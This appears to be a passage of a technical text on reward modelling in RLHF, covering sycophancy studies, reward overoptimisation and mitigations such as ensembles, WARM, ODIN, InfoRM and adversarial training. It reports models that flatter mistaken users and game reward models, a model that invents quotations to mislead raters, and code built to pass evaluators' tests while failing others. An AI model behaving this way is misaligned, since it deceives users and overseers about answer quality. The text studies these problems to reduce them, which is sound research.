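Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from those features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

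No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can greatly amplify an advantage of that size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 56% of its comparisons has a reward 0.24 higher than its competitor's. At β = 0.1, the tilting formula multiplies the odds that the policy produces that response rather than its competitor by about 11.

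Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed convincingly. They had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 samples, so these were unusually persuasive. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Against a correction that explained the mistake, agreement usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (The 95% is less damning than it looks, since a bare correction is also a less helpful answer.)

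Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced both changing answers to suit the user's belief and repeating the user's errors. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though, repeated errors became more common, as did feedback slanted towards the user's taste. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only source.

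These results cover only 2023 models and one dataset, and they measure how often responses agreed with the user's views but not how often that agreement was justified. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined both. They used a grader model to score how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

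| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed equally. Much of the remaining preference for agreement concerned valid claims, which a good answer should agree with. This weakens the explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery. The exception is in Chatbot Arena, where users with invalid moral or interpersonal claims clearly favoured answers that took their side (+23.4).

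Preference labels can mislead a reward model even when each one is correct. Suppose 80% of comparisons concern valid claims, and annotators prefer the more agreeable answer in 60% of them. The other 20% concern false claims, and there they prefer it in 45%. Overall, annotators prefer the more agreeable answer 57% of the time, so a reward model that can't tell valid claims from false ones learns to reward agreement for both.

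Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing the data by type of claim and reweighting it. In this example, counting each comparison about a false claim eight times brings the overall figure to exactly 50% without changing any labels. The drawback is that a fifth of the data now carries two-thirds of the weight, which amplifies any noise in it. They only audited labels and did not train a reward model on the reweighted data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

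It may also help to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with raising the question of whether to separate these roles. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because a rater who shares the misconception in a prompt will favor answers that agree with it. The +23.4 gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since voters there judge answers to their own questions, but over all claims the gap is larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right. Separating the roles is also difficult in a live conversation of several turns, because the person typing has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

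### Answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct

Raters who can't check an answer can only judge how convincing it is. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF then teaches models to persuade raters instead of answering accurately. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. The story model's reward came from a reward model trained either on human judgements of such arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge the answer to each story question, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

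| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The story model had learned to invent quotations and statistics that looked authoritative. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

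The story results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the story. Since the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer and the reward model had no way to identify the correct answer, training could teach the policy little except how to sound right.

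They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and reasoning before the answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. But accuracy did not fall in that run, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or the prompting. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where truncation affected about a third of the problems.

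So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it is still a good illustration of what happens when nobody in the process can check the answer. Raters should therefore see everything they need to verify a response, have time to use it, and be able to say that they can't tell. The reward model needs the same material as input. A designer can test whether the material is sufficient with little effort, as Chandna and colleagues did, by asking a capable model whether the text is enough to determine the right answer.

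### An audit of five cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied how much reward models rely on five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Longer responses also tend to contain more information, so comparing ordinary responses can't isolate the effect of length. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite a response to strengthen one cue and change nothing else, then rewrite the result to remove that cue. They compared the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that both versions would carry the general traces of GPT-4o's rewriting.

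They did this for 100 questions per cue and scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data. Human raters judged the same pairs, except that for vagueness, where the questions were about language-technology research, three of the researchers did the judging. On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

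The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference as a bonus for structure alone would add 0.64 points to a structured response's reward. At β = 0.1, that is enough to multiply the policy's odds of producing a structured response by about 600.

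However, structure may not be a misleading cue in this test. The reward models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it at about the same rate. A preference in the data misleads only when the reward model extends it beyond what raters would endorse. Detecting this requires new human judgements on pairs that isolate the cue, because counting the training labels can't reveal it.

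To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples. For each cue, they took training pairs in which neither response contained it, used GPT-4o to insert it into the rejected response, and kept the label. This produced 500 to 1,000 new pairs per cue (750 for jargon). Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though results varied widely between cues. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

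| Cue | Rater agreement (chance is about 75%) | Change in disagreement, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.9% | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | 80.7% | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly more than noise. For structure and sycophancy, the disagreement rose slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that the reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often. Counterexamples always put the cue in the rejected answer, so they train the reward model to avoid the cue whether or not the model relied on it too much. A designer should therefore check how often the reward model and people each choose answers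 with the cue before adding counterexamples, and stop adding them when the two rates match. Including pairs where the preferred answer has the cue would help train the model to ignore the cue rather than penalize it.

The reward model still disagrees with the raters' majority on 32.5% of these pairs, but the rate for ordinary responses may be different because these pairs were built to differ in little besides the cue. Some of the disagreement comes from the raters. If three people choose almost at random when judging a flattering answer, their majority is close to random too, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with it almost half the time. Retraining can't remove that part. Some is overcorrection, and some is reliance on cues that the counterexamples failed to remove. After training on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models still chose the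 longer version 45.2% of the time, against 33.7% for people. The experiment doesn't show how much each source contributes. It also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the repaired reward would write less padding.

### When a cue in the reward changes the policy

An audit finds that the reward favours some behaviour, say agreement with mistaken users. How much more of that behaviour will training produce? Shapira and colleagues derive an answer from the tilting formula. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so the formulas below are converted.)

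Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The Z in the tilting formula is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the behaviour's frequency under the reference policy from its frequency under the ideal policy leaves a covariance:

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(r/β) over the reference policy's own responses is positive. The behaviour does not have to cause the high reward. If agreeing answers happen to be better written, a reward model that rewards only the quality of the writing will still make agreement more common.

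When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies. Write p for the share of the reference policy's responses that show the behaviour, and call the difference in average reward between responses with and without it the mean reward gap. Then

change in frequency ≈ p(1 − p) × mean reward gap / β

Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users in 30% of its responses, and agreeing responses score 0.4 points higher on average. At β = 1, agreement rises by approximately 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points, to 38.4%. If every agreeing response scores exactly 0.4 points more than every correcting one, the exact figure is 39.0%, so the approximation is close. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives an impossible 114%, while the exact figure is 96%.

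The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided. If it agrees in only 1% of its responses, the same gap at β = 1 adds about 0.4 points. Teaching a model to correct people before reinforcement learning therefore gives some protection, although the tilting formula still gives extra weight to the rare agreeing response when β is small. With strong optimisation, the highest rewards in each group matter more than the averages, and the direction of the change can reverse.

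The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses comes from the comparisons, but an audit that only counts wins can get its sign wrong. For a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing responses win 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so their average reward is slightly lower than that of correcting responses.

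Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap is positive, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three open reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As predicted, when the researchers used best-of-n sampling from another model, agreement became more common on those prompts as n grew and less common on the others.

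That is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size. The largest reward model had only 7 billion parameters. One system prompt told the generator to support the user and another told it to be accurate, so the two groups of responses may also differ in tone or length, which the experiment didn't control for. On most prompts the gap favoured correction, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation reduced some forms of sycophancy and increased others.

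### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If better data isn't available, the designer can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues ask for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, while agreeing with mistaken users no more often than the reference policy does. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

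λ = max(0, β × log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. In the simple case where agreement always scores 0.4 more, λ is 0.4, the bonus disappears, and the model still agrees 30% of the time. If correction already has the advantage, λ is zero and the reward is unchanged.

The 30% is a limitation, because the penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce what the reference policy already had. A designer who wants less can choose a larger λ, but the resulting policy will be further from the ordinary solution. Calculating λ separately for each prompt is also impractical in large-scale training, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average. They tested none of this in training. They support the penalty with a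 proof about ideal policies, and their experiments cover only the reward gap and its effects.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from the internal activations of an open reward model. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward did. They asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and used best-of-n sampling with n up to 32. As n increased, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more with the original reward and less with the penalty.

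This shows that the idea can work under mild optimisation. Choosing among 32 samples puts far less pressure on a probe than thousands of training steps would. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance for later work, and they warn that probes can be brittle. Results from Wen and colleagues support this warning. A probing method that had detected deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly did little better than guessing on the flawed programs from their RLHF model.

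Any such penalty depends on a detector for agreement, and Shapira's version also has to identify which users are mistaken, since otherwise it penalizes deserved agreement. Small gaps in detection can greatly weaken the penalty. Suppose the detector in the running example misses one agreeing response in five, perhaps because the agreement is only implied. At β = 1 the penalty remains mostly effective, and agreement rises from 30% to 32%. At β = 0.1 agreement rises to 83%, and the detector misses nearly all of it. The detector is part of the proxy reward, so its designer has to keep labelling fresh responses from the current policy, as with the reward model.

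## Training a reward model that is harder to exploit

Even a reward model trained on well-collected comparisons makes errors, and the usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs, misses many of the errors that a policy exploits. For this test, developers set some comparisons aside before training and count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs can mislead

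Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so responses that are rare in training are also rare in the held-out set and hardly affect accuracy there. In the earlier example, where 1% of responses were nonsense, only about 2% of random pairs compare nonsense with something better. A reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong loses about two percentage points of accuracy, yet at β = 1 the ideal policy for it produces nonsense 56% of the time.

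Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree about which responses are best. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. At the largest of three sizes, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also scored each model's top picks much lower than that model did. This gap did not disappear in larger models.

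Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it moves the policy further than picking from 16 samples does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tracked a reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses, using a larger model as the gold reward. As the KL divergence grew in an ordinary run, accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance level.

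Held-out accuracy is also a poor check on the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of training pairs, and accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. With more swaps, the reward model relied more on length. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

### Ensembles

Since reward models with the same accuracy make different errors, a designer can train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k members:

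- mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- worst case: min(r₁, …, r_k)
- uncertainty penalty: r̄ − λ · Var(r₁, …, r_k), where λ sets the weight of the penalty

Averaging the ensemble's scores reduces the effect of one member's overestimate but doesn't remove it. Taking the minimum score removes it if at least one other member scores the response correctly. The uncertainty penalty lowers the reward wherever the members disagree, even when the high score was right.

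Suppose three reward models in an ensemble score a sound answer, an answer with an invented quotation, and an answer split into needless bullet points. Only model A overrates the answer with the invented quotation, but all three overrate the one with bullet points.

| Response | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
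| Invented quotation | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Needless bullets | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Suppose the reference policy produces these responses 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. With member A alone as the reward and β = 0.5, the tilting formula gives a policy that invents quotations 94% of the time. Using the mean reduces this to 8%, and using either of the other two rules reduces it to less than 1%. Needless bullets rise from 5% to between 27% and 29% under all three rules. At β = 0.2 they reach 89% even with the minimum, because every member makes the same mistake.

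The minimum also fails if the members' scores have different zero points. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so members B and C would fit the comparisons equally well if 5 points were added to all their scores for this prompt. The minimum would then always be A's score, and the invented quotation would win again. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

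Coste and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on small models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, averaging the members' rewards still led to overoptimisation on the noisy labels, but taking the minimum or penalising uncertainty did not. In PPO, the latter two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three.

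This setup was easy for ensembles because random label flips don't favour any particular cue, so the members have no common bias to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and easily found mistakes that ensemble members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against a five-member ensemble, about half of responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

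*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is optimal for the members' average reward. This is the policy the designer wanted if the members' errors average out, but if they share a bias, a larger ensemble only reproduces that bias more reliably.

Reward models in an ensemble share fewer errors when they come from different pretraining runs. When Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling on summaries, the chosen summary beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. The judge was a larger model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the reward models' errors. Few teams can afford to pretrain a model five times, but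 combining reward models built on different public base models might have a similar effect.

Ensembles should also be compared with a single, larger reward model. Ono and colleagues did this by applying the uncertainty penalty to an ensemble of three smaller models, which kept the total size comparable. On summarisation, the ensemble did worse than the single model for all four policies they tried. The strongest policy, for example, beat human-written summaries 81.8% of the time with the ensemble and 89.9% with the single model. The ensemble did better on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where the smaller of two policies scored 38.3% with the ensemble and 26.9% with the single model. That policy had scored 37.8% before reinforcement learning, so the ensemble mainly kept it from getting worse.

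Giving one reward model several final layers, or heads, takes less compute than training several separate models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that optimizing against three heads on a shared network gave about the same gold reward as optimizing against three separate models. But the heads share everything below the last layer, so they probably share more errors than separately pretrained models do.

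Ono and colleagues' own method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Training makes a rollout more likely if its reward is above its group's average and less likely if it is below. They calculate how far the weights of the final layer would have to move to reverse that direction:

distance = |reward − group average| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the list of features that the final layer reads for the rollout, and h̄ is the average of h over the group. Rollouts with a small distance get less weight in training, or a negative weight. On summarisation, this weighting raised the smallest policy's win rate from 21% to 60%, but a slightly larger policy gained nothing. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method.

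### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models during training takes a lot of compute. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, averages the members' weights instead of their scores to produce a single reward model. If the members differed only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights would give the same result as averaging their scores. When other layers differ too, the results are only similar, and the method works only if all members start from the same pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues also argue that weight averaging discards some of what individual members have memorised from wrong labels.

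However, a single averaged model can't provide a minimum score or a measure of disagreement, so in the example above it would behave roughly like the mean and still rank the invented quotation above the sound answer. WARM also can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which was the most useful kind of variety in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

In the original experiments, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. An indirect comparison with ordinary ensembles is less favorable to WARM. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested its own method against WARM and against an ensemble that averages its members' scores, using four language models and four sets of prompts. In all 16 cases, the method won more often against WARM than against the ensemble.

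### A length score to throw away

If the designer already knows which misleading cue to remove, a more direct approach is possible. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two final layers, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of their scores to the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adds a second loss:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

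Lowering this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A third term keeps the two layers' weights orthogonal. The length layer therefore captures much of the link between length and the raters' choices, and the designer discards that layer before reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 comparisons. In the test data, the preferred response was the longer one 66% of the time.

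| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred response longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, preferred response shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation between reward and length almost disappears and accuracy falls only slightly, but when raters preferred the shorter response, the reward model still scores the longer one higher more than half the time. This may be because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts. A reward could favour the longer of two answers to the same question and still show no correlation with length over the whole batch.

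GPT-4 scored policies trained with ODIN higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model when their answers were of similar length. This held even after the researchers had tuned the ordinary policies with reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers to a sample of the prompts also preferred ODIN's.

The method needs a cue that a program can measure. It also treats any effect of length as a mistake, although some questions need long answers. Correcting for length may also lead to other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, much as padding returned in the earlier example once the reward model stopped overrating nonsense.

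### Restricting what the reward model can use

Miao and colleagues try to remove irrelevant features without naming them. Their method, InfoRM, makes the reward model compress each response into a list of numbers with some random noise added, and computes the reward from that list alone. The objective is

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the response, S its compressed version, Y the rater's choice, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping what predicts the choice. The second, with weight c, penalises keeping anything else.

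With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with InfoRM won 70.6% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm prompts and lost 11.8% against one trained on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty. The InfoRM policy also won more often than it lost against policies trained with the ensembles. When a KL penalty was added to the ordinary reward model, the resulting policy did better than InfoRM's on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. InfoRM still did much better on helpfulness prompts.

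InfoRM's objective removes only features that don't help to predict the raters' choices. Length and a confident tone often do help, so InfoRM should reduce accidental errors more than biases that come from the raters themselves.

### Training on exploits

A designer who finds an exploit can add it to the reward model's training data as a rejected response. In adversarial training, the designer does this repeatedly, each time optimising a policy against the current reward model, collecting the highest-scoring responses, asking people to compare them with ordinary good answers, and retraining the reward model on the results. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for exploits in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) by training a policy to find poor responses that a reward model scores highly. They report that adding these responses to the training data made later reinforcement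 learning more stable.

The counterexamples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added are a simpler version of the same idea, with the same risk of overcorrection.

Another limit is that the training covers only the exploits someone has found. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs of a sound response and a hacked version of it. On average, the models scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but several did worse than chance on particular hacks. One 3-billion-parameter model got only 21.4% of pairs right when the hack removed hedges. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of hack. Because accuracy varies so much by hack, a designer should keep a few kinds of exploit out of the training data and use them to check whether the repair also works on exploits the model wasn't trained on.

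### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes, and collecting new human comparisons takes weeks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels.

R2M gives the reward model both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes for that text. A small attention module combines the reward model's own representation with these hidden states. Their influence starts at zero and grows to at most 30% or 40%. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for each prompt as preferred and rejected responses, and trains the attention module and the reward model's final layer on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so this training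 takes little compute.

R2M raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5% and made its answers shorter. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%. On summarisation, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but updating the final layer on its own scores without the hidden states reduced it to 66.9%. The hidden states therefore seem to supply useful information that the text-based scores lack.

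It is less clear that R2M can correct a serious exploit. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, until training collapsed. In such a case, R2M would label the apologetic rollout as preferred because it has the highest score, and so train the reward model to favour apologies even more. Hidden states do differ between hacked and normal responses: the average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. But the labels contain no information about which group is bad. Huang and colleagues use the case to illustrate the problem and do not test R2M on it.

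Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. DeepSeek's work on proofs was better protected against this because the researchers labelled new proofs that were hard for the verifier to judge, which added information from outside the loop. R2M looks more useful for updating a mostly sound reward model between rounds of human labelling than for replacing that labelling.

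### What benchmarks predict

Many teams choose a published reward model instead of training one, usually using a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* is harder than most because each prompt typically has one good response and three worse ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. It covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over the others.

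Scores on the benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well. They predicted PPO results less well, since a high-scoring reward model could still train a policy badly if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The paper therefore recommends applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

Razin and colleagues give another reason why accuracy isn't enough in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but training also depends on by how much. In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each response, the gradient of the expected reward for response y is

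π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The overall size of this gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. If a reward model gives all of these responses nearly the same score, the policy learns slowly even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models and confirm it in experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, where less accurate reward models sometimes trained better policies. Since the variance of the reward depends on the policy's responses, a reward model that suits one policy may be a poor choice for another.

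Suppose a poor, a fair and a good response are equally likely before training. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 0.5, wrongly putting poor above fair. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good response 37% of the time under the first model and 98% of the time under the second.

Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this, but it would also multiply any noise in them by 50. Group methods such as GRPO already do something similar when they divide by the group's standard deviation. Huang and colleagues note that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a group of rollouts late in training, and that GRPO may then reinforce some of them at random. High variance isn't good in itself either, since overrating an exploit also produces it. A fair comparison would first put the candidate reward models'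 scores on the same overall scale, then measure how much of the variation lies between responses to the same prompt and check whether it follows real quality.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Use a benchmark to make a shortlist.** Look at the parts closest to the intended task and discard clearly weak models. Small differences near the top mean little, given how differently Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 equally accurate models behaved. Prefer candidates that share the policy's base model, as *RewardBench 2* suggests for PPO.

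2. **Score the policy's own responses.** Draw perhaps 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and have people compare some of the pairs. Keep candidates that agree with the people and separate good responses from bad ones by a useful margin. Ono and colleagues' results support checking accuracy on the policy's own responses, and Razin and colleagues' support checking variance, but nobody has established a threshold for either.

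3. **Try known exploits.** Edit good responses to add padding, flattery, false confidence or whatever else the policy is likely to try, and look at the result for each exploit separately. *HARVE* shows that a respectable average can hide a score below chance. It is plausible that reward models that pass will train better policies, but the evidence for this is thin.

4. **Run best-of-n sampling with increasing n.** Check the chosen responses against a gold reward, and drop a candidate if quality falls while its score rises. This is cheap and has revealed differences that accuracy missed. It is also a mild test: at n = 64 the KL divergence is at most 3.2, and some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs went beyond 100.

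5. **Train briefly with the last two or three candidates.** Use the same prompts and β for each, and compare gold reward at equal KL divergence. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive, and a short run can still miss exploits that appear later. Then read the highest-scoring responses from each run. If the candidates disagree about the worst of them, an ensemble is worth its cost. If they all score the same bad response highly, the designer needs new comparisons.

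## Rescaling and bounding the reward

Designers often transform a reward model's scores before training the policy on them, for example by capping them. Some of these transformations leave the best policy unchanged, others have the same effect as changing β, and a few change which responses the policy favours.

### Constants, scales and curves

Bradley-Terry training determines the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, because dividing by Z(x) in the tilting formula cancels it.

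With discounting, adding a constant to every score changes how short and long responses compare. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor below 1 shrinks a reward at the end of a long response more than the same reward at the end of a short one. With a factor of 0.999, adding 5 to every score gives a 100-token response about 1.5 points more than a 500-token one. Subtracting 5 favours the longer response by the same amount.

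Multiplying every score by k is equivalent to dividing β by k, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces its case for reshaping rewards with a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the ideal policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises that to 69%, but keeping the original rewards and cutting β to a third has the same effect.

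GRPO is an exception, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this cancels any rescaling of the rewards. According to *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), GRPO without clipping and with very large groups tilts the reference policy by the exponential of the standardised reward divided by β. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the penalty as GRPO first defined it and derive a different function of the reward, but rescaling has no effect in either case. In effect, each prompt has its own β, proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. A one-point lead in reward counts 20 times as much on a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.1 as on one where it is 2.

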